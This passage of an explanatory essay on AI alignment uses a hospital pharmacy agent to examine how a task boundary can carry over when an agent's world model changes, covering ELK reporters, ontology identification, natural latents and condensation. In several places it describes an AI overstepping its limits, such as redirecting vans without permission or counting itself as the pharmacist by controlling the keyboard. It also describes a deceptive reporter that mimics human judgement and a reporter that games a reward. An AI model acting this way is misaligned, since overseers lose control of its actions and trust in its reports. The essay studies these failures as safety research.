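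One of their examples shows what "varied enough" means. An evaluator scores four blocks of code that may differ in vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block has a vulnerability, but the evaluator doesn't notice any vulnerabilities in the four blocks. The scores are equally consistent with disliking vulnerabilities and with liking them, so a system that learns from the scores could end up rewarding insecure code. Adding a fifth block with a vulnerability that the evaluator does notice removes the ambiguity, even though the evaluator still misses the first one. Similarly, hospital managers could teach the agent whether vans are inside the boundary without catching every redirected van, but they would have to catch one occasionally.

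In practice nobody can write down λ. Lang and Forré propose using the internal activations of a foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data, as the machine's ontology. They cite evidence that such networks represent many human concepts linearly. To imitate the person's limited understanding, they suggest prompting the network to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and it needs experiments.

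### Searching each new model for a description

Another approach uses only a description of the concept, not the old model. Arbital outlines it for diamonds. The designers first restrict the agent to models in a language they can read, with recognisable objects, causes and categories. They then describe carbon as a pattern: a thing made of six small things of one kind, near six of a second kind and six of a third, and joined to four similar things in a tetrahedron by sharing things of the first kind. A program searches the agent's model for this pattern and repeats the search whenever the model changes, so nobody needs to know in advance how the agent will categorise diamond.

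The method requires people to understand the language well enough to guess what the concept will look like in it. This is reasonable for a model built from labelled objects, but much less reasonable for a large neural network. The pattern must also match only one thing. For example, a hospital might describe its pharmacy as a place that receives medicine in bulk from several suppliers, keeps it in locked or refrigerated storage, and sends it out in quantities for a ward or patient. That description would probably still match the pharmacy after the agent had reorganised its records, but it might also match the drug store in the emergency department.

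The wording of a description determines whether the disputed consignments are counted, even if its author never thought about vans. "Keeps it in storage" excludes vans and trolleys, which gives a count of 60. Adding "together with anything on its way there" would raise the count to 75.

Descriptions have another weakness when the agent can change the things they mention. An agent allowed to act on any place matching the description could make a ward match by installing a lockable refrigerator and arranging for suppliers to deliver there.

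### Pointing at the cause of labelled examples

People can recognise many things that they would struggle to describe. The designers could therefore collect labelled sensor data, such as a thousand photographs that staff have marked "pharmacy stock", and define stock as whatever caused those photographs. When the agent adopts a new world model, it would search that model for the cause of the photographs. Arbital suggests defining diamonds this way, as "the causes of pictures of diamonds".

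This works only if the agent's model represents causes. An arbitrary program that predicts the pixels of a photograph may have no part identifiable as the cause of the picture. A Bayesian network has such parts because it is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects, and a program can follow the arrows back from the picture.

Tracing a labelled photograph's causes turns up too many candidates for what the label means. The boxes of medicine caused the photograph, but so did the lamp, the camera, the clerk who stacked the shelf and the factory that made the medicine. Comparing photographs with and without the label rules out most of these, since the lamp is on in both. It does not rule out the judgement of the person who applied the label. If staff once labelled a photograph of empty cartons as stock, "whatever a clerk would take for stock" fits the examples better than "medicine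 on the shelves".

The photographs don't settle the disputed consignments either. They show boxes on shelves, which count as inside on every reading, and boxes at suppliers, which always count as outside. The hospital could easily add a labelled photograph of a van, which is an advantage over a written description, but someone has to think of that case first.

Arbital also describes a stranger weakness, credited to Christiano. Suppose the agent can reason about distant superintelligences, and can predict that one of them would run many simulations of agents like it. The agent could not tell whether it was one of the simulated agents. With enough simulations, the most probable cause of its photographs would be the simulation, and the superintelligence could make that cause anything it chose. Software that orders antibiotics would not face this problem, but outsiders could move the boundary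 of a much more capable agent this way.

### Training a reporter

Christiano and colleagues propose training a translator, which they call a reporter, instead of writing one. In the pharmacy, staff could ask the reporter whether the morphine is still in the cupboard on ward 4. Christiano and colleagues want a direct translator, which answers from the information in the world model, rather than a human simulator, which only works out what a person would conclude from the video.

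Because people supply the labels, the training data can't favour the direct translator, which reports what is true, over the human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude. On cases that people judge correctly, both reporters match every label. If pharmacists label 1,000 cases and get 5 wrong, the direct translator matches 995 labels and the human simulator matches all 1,000. More careful labelling can at best make their scores equal.

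Christiano and colleagues look for better data in three ways and find a counterexample to each. They judge strategies by the worst case, so they reject any strategy with a single plausible failure. The simplest improvement is to have one person tamper with the cameras in ways that would fool a colleague, and then label the results. The tamperer knows more than the observer, so if there are 100 weaknesses that people could exploit, the tamperer might use number 9 while the observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that copies the observer would then make mistakes. But one that imitates a person who checks all 100 would make none, and it would still miss a trick that depends on undiscovered physics.

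People could also use AI assistants to speed up science until they understand what the network understands. But training a network may be a much more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than any process people can follow. The network would then know things that even the best-informed labellers did not, and the reporter could imitate those labellers instead of reporting what the network knows. The last strategy is to search directly for the changes to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. In the worst case, the best picture has no place for familiar things like diamonds and robbers, and people who adopted it could no longer say where the diamond was. The attempt to solve the rebinding problem would then have re-carved people's own concepts.

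More data alone doesn't seem to be enough, so training also needs some way to favor the direct translator over other reporters that fit the data equally well. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to changes inside the predicting network, since a human simulator might ignore most of the information in the network. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes how a bad reporter could still earn this reward by using the network's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary with the state without conveying what the state means.

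Related work tries to read the truth directly from the network. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) extends the approach with probes, small classifiers that look for patterns in a network's activations that indicate the truth even when the network's output is false. Choosing among patterns that fit the same labels raises the same difficulty, though finding out how often a probe picks the wrong one in practice requires experiments rather than worst-case arguments.

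Even a perfect reporter would not decide how to count the disputed consignments. Christiano and colleagues limit their problem to questions with clear answers and set border cases aside. "Is consignment 41 on a trolley?" has a clear answer, but "Does consignment 41 belong to the pharmacy?" does not. Still, a pharmacist would need an honest answer to the first question to settle the second.

### Drawing the concept narrowly and asking

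The designers could therefore have the agent limit its concept to the clear examples and as little else as possible, and ask a person about the rest. In the pharmacy, the agent would start with the 60 consignments on the shelves and leave the vans and trolleys alone until a pharmacist told it what to do about them. This is the only procedure described here that passes the disputed cases to someone who can settle them.

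An agent that is unsure which concept is right could instead weigh the possibilities, but Arbital advises against this when the alternatives lead to different plans. In the consignments example, suppose the agent gives equal probability to the counts of 60, 75 and 85. A van is inside the boundary on two of the three readings. If the agent gains g by redirecting a van when it is allowed to and loses c when it isn't, it expects to come out ahead whenever (2/3)g is greater than (1/3)c, that is, whenever the gain is more than half the loss. An agent with an urgent shortage to fix would redirect vans without ever learning whether it was allowed to.

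To ask the pharmacist about unclear cases, the agent has to recognise them and phrase its questions in words the pharmacist understands. If its new model sorts medicine by the week in which someone will need it, the pharmacist can't say whether "group 3" is inside the boundary. The reporter has to translate group 3 into shelves and vans, so an unreliable reporter would make the pharmacist's answers unreliable too.

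The agent's concept of the person to ask must also carry over to the new world model, as the diamond maximiser's concept of a programmer had to. Neither of the two ways to define that person guarantees this. If the agent defines the pharmacist as the source of particular sensor data, such as input from one keyboard, then anything that controls the keyboard counts as the pharmacist, including the agent itself. The definition would also stop working when the hospital replaced the keyboard. If the agent instead defines the pharmacist as a certain person in the world, the definition can stop referring to that person in the new model, and the agent can't ask who the pharmacist is because it would first need to know whom to ask.

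A description might help the agent find the right people in a new model. Arbital suggests that an AI's programmers may be unusually easy to find because they are the agents that caused its code. Similarly, the hospital could give its pharmacists a cryptographic key and have the agent accept only signed answers. This would reduce the problem, since checking a signature doesn't depend on the agent's model of people. But an answer signed with a stolen key would also pass the check, so the agent still has to understand that getting hold of the key is not a way of getting permission.

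For a limited system, people might be able to do the rebinding themselves. Arbital notes that this could work if programmers can read the changes to the agent's representation as fast as they happen, or if most routine changes leave certain levels of the model unchanged. A hospital could partly enforce this by pausing the agent whenever it reorganises its stock categories, until an engineer has checked the labels. This is probably the most practical option for the pharmacy today, though it gets harder as the model grows and changes more often.

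### Letting concepts compete for the data

All of these procedures treat a change of concept as a problem for the boundary. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) treats such change as normal, citing how astronomers merged the morning star with the evening star and later stopped calling Pluto a planet. It proposes a rule for how concepts should change, based on how well they compress experience.

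The rule uses Kolmogorov complexity. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it already has y. Let I be everything the pharmacy agent has recorded, and suppose that the agent splits it into two parts, P₁ for inside and P₂ for outside. Hu requires that any two of the three determine the third, which means, among other things, that the split loses no information. The cost of the split is its excess information,

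Δ = K(P₁) + K(P₂) − K(I),

which is the number of extra bits needed to describe the parts separately. A good split has a low cost because its parts have little in common and add little that was not already in I.

When new data X arrives, such as the record of a van, the agent assigns it to one of the two concepts. In the simplest case, it picks the concept that allows the shorter description of X, comparing K(X | P₁) with K(X | P₂). The full rule adds a term that penalizes the choice that makes the border between the parts more complicated.

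Suppose a van's record takes 40 bits to describe given the pharmacy's records, but 25 bits given the outside records, because the supplier's despatch list already names the contents. The van is then placed outside the boundary. If the pharmacy begins copying despatch lists into its own order book, the 40 bits might fall to 10, and the van would be placed inside the boundary even though nobody had given the agent permission to touch it. Trolleys could cross the boundary in the same way when a ward changes its software, so the count of consignments would depend on how the hospital keeps its records.

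The boundary can also be unstable under this theory, because no program can compute K in general and an agent has to use the best compression it has found so far. Hu accepts that data may move from one concept to the other when the agent finds a better compression, and he suggests moving it only when the advantage is clearly larger than the likely error. Minimizing the excess alone also allows a useless solution, in which one concept takes everything, the other is empty and the excess is almost zero. Hu argues that with limited computing power a rival concept would regain some of the data. An agent whose task domain had become the whole world might do a lot of damage before that happened.

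The most useful part for a task boundary is what Hu calls grounds. These are short pieces of fixed information, one for each side, that tell the agent which side is which. A person could outline a cat in the first frame of a video, and a program could then follow the cat through the remaining frames. The agent looks for parts A and B that are cheap to describe given their grounds, Â and B̂, by minimising K(A | Â) + K(B | B̂). The best split obeys, up to small logarithmic terms,

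K(Â) + K(B̂) ≥ K(A) + K(B) − K(I).

The right-hand side is the excess information of the split, so short grounds can pick out only splits with low excess. A few examples might be enough to convey "the boxes on these shelves". If the boundary cuts across what the data have in common, the hospital will need a long specification, however well it chooses its examples. This makes precise the hope behind natural abstractions, that people can indicate a concept roughly and the world's structure will determine the rest.

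Even with grounds, the procedure suits concepts meant to summarise and predict. A task boundary also records what someone has allowed, and a permission can be arbitrary. The hospital might let the agent manage every refrigerator except one, for reasons that are not in the data.

### What the new model has to contain

All of these procedures fail if the new model has lost the distinction that the boundary depends on. In the earlier example, the merged category "in the building" contains 70 consignments, but the hospital meant its boundary to follow the pharmacy's walls. A probabilistic map can do no better than give each consignment a probability of 60/70, or about 0.86, of being inside the pharmacy. These probabilities add up to the correct total of 60, but they give every consignment the wrong status, because each one is either inside or outside. A linear translation also fails, because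 the merged category has only one weight and the shelves and trolleys need different ones.

The agent's new world model no longer separates the trolleys from the building, because the distinction saved no bits. Compression therefore won't restore it. A search for the description finds either nothing or the whole building, and the nearest cause of the labelled photographs is also the building. The agent can't ask the pharmacist about trolleys because it no longer has a concept of them. A reporter could look for the distinction in a lower level of the model, but if no level contains it, the reporter can only guess as a person would.

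The procedures differ in whether anyone would notice a failure. An empty search result is an obvious warning. De Blanc's divergence would stay high even after the best possible fit, and engineers could monitor it, although he sets no threshold for when a fit is too poor to use. The causal definition, the reporter and the compression rule would all return an answer that looked normal.

So each procedure needs the new model to contain something that corresponds to the old concept. This counterpart could be a single variable, a sum of categories, or a pattern spread across many numbers, as long as it separates the same things in the world. The procedures are different ways of finding it, so their results can be compared as a check. Whether a capable learner's model must contain such a counterpart is partly a mathematical question, which the theorems about natural latents are meant to answer.

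## Theorems on when one model's concept must appear in another

Two models can make exactly the same testable predictions and still be completely different inside, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. This matters for any boundary that has to survive a re-carving of the agent's concepts, because accurate predictions don't show that the agent's new model contains anything like *pharmacy stock*. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) identify a kind of concept that must carry over between such models, and prove that no other kind has this guarantee without further assumptions about the models.

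### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. They agree on how to divide some observable part of it into two pieces, X₁ and X₂, and on the probability of each combination of values of X₁ and X₂. But each model explains the observations with its own latent variables. Alice wants to be sure, without looking inside Bob's model, that her latent variable is a function of his, meaning that its value can be worked out from the value of his.

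In the hospital, Alice could be the chief pharmacist and Bob the agent, or they could be last month's and today's versions of the agent. Let X₁ be the stock ledger, in which clerks record every consignment that the pharmacy orders, shelves or sends to a ward. Let X₂ be the picture from a camera facing the shelves.

The ledger and the picture are related because both depend on what is on the shelves. Someone who knows exactly which consignments are there learns almost nothing more about the picture by reading the ledger. The rest of the ledger is about suppliers and vans, and the rest of the picture is about the lighting and the angle of the boxes. Shelf stock therefore satisfies mediation, meaning that the ledger and the picture are independent once the shelf stock is known. Wentworth and Lorell require this of both agents' latent variables, reasoning that anyone who builds such a model wants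 its latent variables to explain why the observations are related.

The redundancy condition requires each part of the data to determine the latent variable by itself. For example, any small patch of a photographed bicycle shows the bicycle's colour. Shelf stock also satisfies redundancy if the clerks keep the ledger up to date, because either the ledger or the picture is then enough to list the stock.

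A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Anyone can measure it from any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and once they know it, examining the molecules in one chunk gives them no further information about the molecules in a distant one.

### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

The central theorem is that if one latent variable, Λ, mediates between the observables, and another, Λ′, is redundant across them, then Λ determines Λ′.

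The exact version has a short proof. Because Λ′ is redundant, one function f₁ computes it from the ledger and another function f₂ computes it from the picture, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal. By mediation, the ledger and the picture are independent given the value of Λ, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if neither varies. Λ′ therefore takes only one value for each value of Λ, which means that Λ determines Λ′.

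For example, suppose the agent's latent variables did not determine whether consignment 41 was on the shelf. Then even someone who knew all their values could predict the picture better by also reading the ledger's entry for consignment 41. The latent variables would not mediate between the ledger and the picture, so the agent's model would break the rules of the setting.

Every mediator determines a natural latent, because a natural latent is redundant, so it is the smallest mediator. It is also the largest redundant variable, because it determines every other redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so they differ only in their labels. The pharmacist's concept of shelf stock can therefore be computed from whatever latent variables the agent uses to explain the ledger and the picture, even if the agent sorts medicine by batch or by the week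 in which someone will need it.

The guarantee holds only if Alice's latent variable satisfies redundancy, because Bob is allowed some very odd models. He could use a copy of the whole ledger as his latent variable. Given the whole ledger, nothing about it remains uncertain, so it is trivially independent of the picture, and mediation holds. He could also use a copy of the picture. For Alice's latent variable to be a function of Bob's whatever he chooses, it must be a function of the ledger alone and also of the picture alone, which is the redundancy condition.

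Goods in transit fail this test because they show up only in the ledger. An agent whose latent variable was a copy of the camera's picture would satisfy every assumption of the theorem, yet nobody could work out from that variable what was in the vans. An agent that plans deliveries will almost certainly have some concept of a van. We expect this because of what the agent does, and the theorem doesn't imply it.

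### Approximate concepts

Hardly any real concept satisfies the two conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version with errors, which they measure in bits of entropy. The result of a fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a certain outcome has none. H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. The redundancy error r is the largest uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after looking at only one part of the data. The mediation error m is the amount of information that the parts still share for someone who knows Λ. The bound is

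H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ m + 2r.

For two observables, it takes only a little algebra to see where the terms come from. Write I(A; B | Λ) for the information that A and B share for someone who already knows Λ. Such a person could remove most of their remaining uncertainty about Λ′ by reading the ledger, so

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; Λ′ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁).

What the ledger reveals about Λ′ is at most what it reveals about the picture, plus whatever the picture fails to settle about Λ′:

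I(X₁; Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₂).

The shared information between ledger and picture is m, and each of the two leftover uncertainties is at most r.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with a coin. Carol thinks every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Λ is the bias and Λ′ is the median of the first batch. The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines its own median exactly, while the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about that median. The bound is therefore 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

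A rough calculation explains the size of the error. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the batches are likely to disagree only if the true bias is within 0.03 of one half. Carol gives that range a probability of about 0.06. If the bias is in that range, the median is close to a fair coin toss, with about one bit of entropy.

The general bound is loose here. One of the two redundancy errors is zero, and tracking the errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. Computing the uncertainty directly gives about 0.04 bits.

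The redundancy error shrinks only with the square root of the number of flips, from 0.92 bits with one flip in each batch to about 0.006 bits with 100,000. The grouping of the data also matters, because the proven bound grows with the number of observables. Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two blocks of 500. Similarly, the hospital should compare a whole ledger with a whole camera record, rather than treat each entry and picture as a separate observable.

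### How many mistakes a bound in bits allows

A boundary sorts things into inside and outside, so the hospital needs to know how often an agent could get a yes-or-no question wrong. If the less likely answer has probability p, the entropy of the question is at least 2p bits. The best guess is therefore wrong with probability at most half the remaining entropy, so a bound of 0.12 bits allows an error probability of up to 6%.

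The theorem doesn't determine which cases make up that 6%. If the question is whether a randomly chosen consignment is on the shelves, six of the hospital's 100 consignments could be misclassified. They might be scattered among all 100, or they might all be among the 10 on ward trolleys, in which case the agent would treat most of the trolley medicine as its own stock. The bound is also an average over ordinary circumstances, so it gives little protection if the agent looks for exceptions.

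In the coin example, the errors all occur when the bias is close to one half. Any yes-or-no concept that depends on a threshold in a graded quantity will have fringe cases like these, and more data only narrows the range around the threshold where errors occur. To guarantee an error rate of one in a thousand using the general bound, Carol would need about 3.4 million flips in each batch.

### Shelves, vans and trolleys

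Consider a randomly chosen one of the hospital's 100 consignments, its entry in the ledger, and whether it appears in the camera's picture.

If the clerks are up to date, both redundancy errors for "on the shelves" are zero, and the concept carries over exactly to any model that explains how the ledger and the picture are related. For "in a van", the redundancy error is zero for the ledger but large for the picture. Of the 40 consignments that don't appear in the picture, 15 are in vans, which leaves 0.95 bits of uncertainty about each of the 40, or 0.38 bits on average over all 100. Half of that gives a guaranteed error rate of at most 19%, which is useless because someone who always guessed that a consignment was not in a van would be wrong 15% of the time.

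The theorem therefore constrains the core of the pharmacy's task domain tightly and the fringe only loosely. Even in the core, the constraint depends on accurate records. If the clerks record trolleys only at the end of the day, the ledger might list 70 consignments as shelved when only 60 are. The ledger's error for "on the shelves" would then rise to 0.41 bits, and the theorem would allow the agent to be wrong about one consignment in five.

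The merged category "in the building", which combines the 60 shelved consignments with the 10 on trolleys, is not a counterexample because it does not mediate between the ledger and the picture. Someone who knows only that a consignment is in the building can still use an up-to-date ledger to predict whether it appears in the picture, so the mediation error is 0.41 bits. The theorem then allows 0.41 bits of uncertainty about the shelves, which is exactly the amount the merger creates. An agent can merge the two categories only if it stops trying to predict either the ledger or the picture, or keeps the distinction elsewhere in its model.

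The hospital could enlarge the guaranteed core by keeping independent records of the things it cares about. For example, if every van carried a scanner that logged its contents, goods in transit would appear in both the ledger and the van's log, and the vans' contents would be a natural latent over those two records. The hospital would still have to decide whether the vans belong to the agent's task.

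### When there is no natural latent

Many pairs of observables have no exact natural latent. One exists if and only if the observables are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint between them, which is a quantity that can be determined with certainty from either observable alone. Two refrigerator alarms that each sound half the time and agree 90% of the time have no exact natural latent, because no quantity that varies can be determined with certainty from either alarm alone. Using one alarm's state as the latent satisfies mediation, but observing the other alarm leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about that state.

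Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents wherever a system loses most of its details but preserves a few. If one component of a system's state almost certainly stays the same over a run long enough to thoroughly scramble the rest, that component is approximately a natural latent between the starting and final states. In the pharmacy, the arrangement of shelves persists in this way from one week to the next, but the movement of the air does not. Who may sign for morphine may also stay the same for months, but only while the hospital keeps its policy.

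In 2023, other alignment researchers reviewed Wentworth's earlier theorems. One of these assumes that a small summary captures all the information the data contain about some underlying variable, and derives a simple mathematical form for the data. A reviewer objected that the theorem assumes such summaries exist, when the interesting question is why they exist so often. Wentworth accepted that this was a large gap. The 2025 theorem likewise describes what follows if a natural latent exists, but does not show how common natural latents are.

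The reviewers also objected that the earlier theorems held only in infinite limits, such as infinitely many variables or an infinite distance between parts of a system. The speed of a turning gear matters to someone a few feet away but is lost in noise long before it reaches another galaxy, so a theory of what survives at infinity leaves out the gear's speed. The world also contains only finitely many windows, and in at least one case the infinite result was not the limit of the finite ones. Wentworth agreed, and later said the finite case was harder than he expected. The 2025 error bound answers this objection well because it applies to two observables and a thousand coin flips.

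Two batches of flips give nearly the same estimate of a coin's bias but don't determine its exact value, so the bias satisfies only a looser, statistical form of redundancy. A related open problem is whether every approximate natural latent in this looser sense guarantees that one exists in the strict sense. A proof announced in 2025 had a fatal flaw.

### When the models stop agreeing

The theorem requires both models to make the same predictions about the observables, but an agent learns by changing its predictions. Suppose the pharmacy agent discovers that night staff often enter deliveries in the ledger hours late. It now expects mismatches between the ledger and the picture that the pharmacist does not expect, so their predictions differ and the theorem no longer applies.

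Wentworth and Lorell reasonably reply that X₁ and X₂ need not include everything the agents observe. The agents can disagree about other things as long as they make the same predictions about some part of the world. Here, restricting X₁ and X₂ to the daytime records would make the guarantee hold for daytime stock. A small disagreement is tolerable too, because a lemma in the paper's appendix implies that a slight divergence between the two sets of predictions increases the mediation error by the same amount.

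The guarantee covers only what the agents still agree about, and a boundary is most at risk when the agent has learned something its designers don't know. The designers would then have trouble identifying the part of the world where the predictions still match, because they could compare the agent's forecasts with their own only for observables they had thought to check.

All this presupposes that the agent makes predictions. A theorem that Jonathan Richens and colleagues published in 2025 gives a reason to expect capable agents to do so. Any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals involving many steps, with a limited rate of failure, must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and an observer can recover that model from the agent's choices. The observer could offer the pharmacy agent a choice between two goals for 100 orders from a certain supplier, getting at most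 10 late deliveries or getting more than 10. By varying the threshold and noting where the agent's choice switches, the observer learns roughly the rate of late deliveries implied by the agent's choices. Longer goals and lower failure rates require a more accurate model, while an agent that pursues only immediate results need not have one.

This theorem supports the assumption of shared predictions, since two very capable agents in the same environment must both have nearly accurate models of it. It gives less support for shared concepts, because it takes the possible states of the environment as given and recovers only the probabilities of moving between them. Work on natural latents addresses how an agent groups those states into shelves, vans and pharmacies.

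### Dividing the data differently

Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the observable world into parts. In 2023 the critics gave a simple example in which this choice determines whether a fact is redundant. Two particles are always either both on the left or both on the right, so the position of either one reveals which side they are on, and that fact is redundant. If a physicist instead describes the same particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, only the centre of mass reveals the side. The fact is no longer redundant, although the description contains exactly the same information.

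An auditor might do this to the pharmacy's records by replacing the ledger and the camera record with the agreed stock level and a list of discrepancies between the two records. The discrepancies alone give very little information about shelf stock, so shelf stock would no longer be redundant across the two parts, and the theorem would not apply.

Wentworth replied that the physical world has a strongly preferred way to be divided, because causes act locally. Sensory data doesn't arrive with the states of five distant places scrambled together, and rearranging the description within one place makes no difference. One of the critics remained sceptical, since physicists often use centres of mass, which combine particles that may be far apart. Wentworth's reply seems good enough for the pharmacy, because the ledger and the camera are separate devices in separate places and any agent receives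 their data separately. It is less convincing for concepts like a budget or a permission, which have no particular location and whose records an agent might reasonably divide in several ways.

### Finding the concept in the model

One variable can determine another without making it easy to work out. The critics' example was a cryptographic scrambling function, which anyone can compute but nobody can practically reverse. The scrambled version of a message determines the message completely, so the two carry the same information, yet someone who has only the scrambled version can't read it. Every theorem about natural latents concerns information in this sense, so the agent's new model could satisfy all the conditions and still hold the shelf stock in a form that its engineers could not decode in any reasonable time.

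Wentworth agreed entirely with this objection and said that the representation of concepts had become his main line of work. In practice, an agent is unlikely to scramble information on purpose, since an agent that uses shelf stock to decide what to order needs the stock information in a usable form. But a form the agent can use in its own computations may still be obscure to a person.

*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) gives conditions under which reading a concept out would be comparatively easy, at least for a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. The theorem assumes that some set of underlying concepts produced the text. Under this assumption, the network's internal representation is approximately a weighted sum of logarithms of probabilities. The sum includes the logarithm of the probability, given the text, of each value that each concept can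 take.

The result needs two conditions. The possible next words must be varied enough that comparing them constrains every number in the representation, and the text must leave almost no doubt about the values of the concepts. The second condition is related to redundancy and fails in the same cases. For example, a conversation that never mentions whether a delivery has left the warehouse doesn't determine whether it is in transit. Even when the theorem applies, someone still has to separate the quantities mixed together in the representation, which generally requires at least as many independent numbers in the representation as there are quantities.

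### Condensation

A natural latent captures one concept, meaning one bundle of information shared between parts of the data. The pharmacy has several overlapping concepts, and Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers such collections. *Condensation* (2025) introduces the theory and notes that it resembles Wentworth's research. *Elementary Condensation* paraphrases the theory's central claim as "there is a right answer" to what the concepts in a body of data are, so agents who divide the data well enough will agree on them.

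Condensation starts with a set of observables and labels each latent variable with the observables it helps explain. *Condensation and Relevance* compares these labels to a library's card catalogue, which readers use to find the books they need for a question. A good model lets someone answer a question about a few observables by consulting only the latent variables with the right labels, without picking up irrelevant information.

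*A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* explains how the theory turns this into a score. The score for a group of observables is the sum of the entropies of the latent variables that contribute to it, counting for each variable only the entropy that remains once the variables above it are known. This sum is at least the entropy of the observables, and the closer it is to that bound, the better the model.

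Suppose the ledger and the picture share 10 bits of information about the shelves. The ledger contains another 4 bits about the vans and the picture another 3 about the lighting, so their entropies are 14 and 13 bits, and together they have 17. Three ways of organising this information give different scores:

| Model | Ledger alone (minimum 14) | Picture alone (minimum 13) | Both (minimum 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
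| Separate variables for shelves, vans and lighting | 14 | 13 | 17 |
| The whole ledger as one variable, then the lighting | 14 | 17 | 17 |
| One variable for everything | 17 | 17 | 17 |

All three models predict the data equally well. The one with separate variables scores perfectly because explaining a picture of the shelves with it requires no information about the vans. The other two models require that information.

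The summary's example uses 36 points on a plane, in four clusters of roughly the same shape that are arranged in two groups. A model that generates each point from all the earlier ones does badly on most subsets, and so does a neural network that produces all the points from a single random input. A model with separate variables for the cluster centres, the group centres and the common shape does much better. Its score is imperfect because a few points don't determine the centre of a cluster exactly.

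If two models score perfectly on every group of observables, their concepts correspond. Each latent variable in one model, together with all the variables above it, determines its counterpart in the other, and vice versa. A perfect score requires redundancy, meaning that any single observation a latent variable contributes to must be enough to determine it. When the scores are good but not perfect, information may leak into neighbouring concepts. Eisenstat's more general theorem limits the effect of this leakage by comparing a concept in one model with a slightly larger collection in the other.

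*A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* shows that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case. Any natural latent gives a simple condensation, though the mediation and redundancy errors add. Conversely, a condensation gives a natural latent for a group of observables when the group has no finer structure. Otherwise it gives a weaker kind, which one can recover from all but one of the observables, but not necessarily from each alone.

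This suits the pharmacy better than a single pair of records. Suppose the pharmacy has a ledger, a shelf camera, and scanners in the vans and on the trolleys. A good condensation would have one variable for shelf stock that contributes to the ledger and the camera, another for goods in transit that contributes to the ledger and the van scanners, and a third for the trolleys. Two agents with good condensations would then have matching versions of all three, including those for goods in transit and the trolleys, which the ledger and the camera could not guarantee.

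Whether real data allows good condensations is much less clear. *Research Directions in Condensation* gives an example in which the observables are rolls of biased dice, or sums of two such rolls, and the latent variables are the biases. It acknowledges that less artificial examples would help. The existing conditions work best when concepts differ clearly in scale, and they are hard to apply even to a photograph of a tree. The tree's position affects more pixels than a branch's position does, but the branch may be so large that nobody can work out the tree's outline without seeing the branch.

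A random walk, in which a quantity goes up or down by one at each step, is a cleaner test. A model can record the quantity's value at the midpoint of the whole period, then at the midpoint of each half, and so on, or it can divide the period at other points. When two models divide the period differently, their variables don't correspond one to one, but a few variables in one model nearly determine each variable in the other. If a hospital's concepts turn out to be like this, engineers who search a model that divides the hospital differently for a single variable that means "pharmacy" may find nothing, even though a few of its variables together nearly determine that concept.

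## Philosophical arguments that concepts depend on the observer

The theorems about natural latents describe what follows if the world contains a suitably distinctive feature. Many philosophers have argued that evidence leaves people, and by extension machines, free to divide the world into categories in many ways. If they are right, a boundary stated in shared concepts may work only among minds with similar senses, goals and histories.

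### Rival theories that fit the same evidence

Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, asked whether every scientific theory has a rival that makes the same predictions and yet contradicts it. He left the question open. He didn't count rivals that differ only in vocabulary, because he treated two theories as the same if reinterpreting the terms of one turns it into the other. On this view, an agent that swapped the words "shelf" and "van" throughout its model would still have the same model.

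The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives a standard example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or drifting at a constant speed. Observers can measure how fast objects move relative to each other, but they cannot detect the drift, so a task boundary should not depend on quantities like it. The rule "Leave the crates at rest" is usable if it means at rest relative to the loading bay.

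One way to dismiss such rivals is to deny that they are really different. *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination* (Frost-Arnold and Magnus, 2010) examines this reply, including an argument adapted from the philosopher John Norton. Norton reasoned that if a proof short enough for a journal article can show that two theories always agree, the theories must be so similar in structure that they may be one theory in two forms. This is mildly encouraging for rebinding, because a proof that two models agree probably supplies much of the translation between them.

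Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin added that agreement between theories may not last, since new instruments can distinguish theories that older ones could not. Two models of the pharmacy might make the same predictions about every barcode scan, but different predictions once the hospital installs shelves that weigh their contents.

Quine held that people test their beliefs together, as a web, so a failed prediction shows only that something in the web is wrong. Suppose the pharmacy agent expects 60 consignments on the shelves and the camera shows 59. Someone may have taken one, the camera may have missed one, or a clerk may have made a mistake. Or perhaps the agent should decide that a box in the returns tray was never "on the shelves", which would change the concept but not the facts.

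If an observation conflicts with a theory, it may not be obvious whether to revise the theory or another assumption. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and supposed that there was another planet, which led them to Neptune. They tried to explain Mercury's deviations the same way, but the planet they proposed, Vulcan, did not exist.

Quine thought that people usually make the smallest change they can to their least central beliefs. An agent that did the same would avoid changing the concepts on which most of its predictions depend. It could easily revise a task boundary that helps it predict very little.

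### Goodman's "grue"

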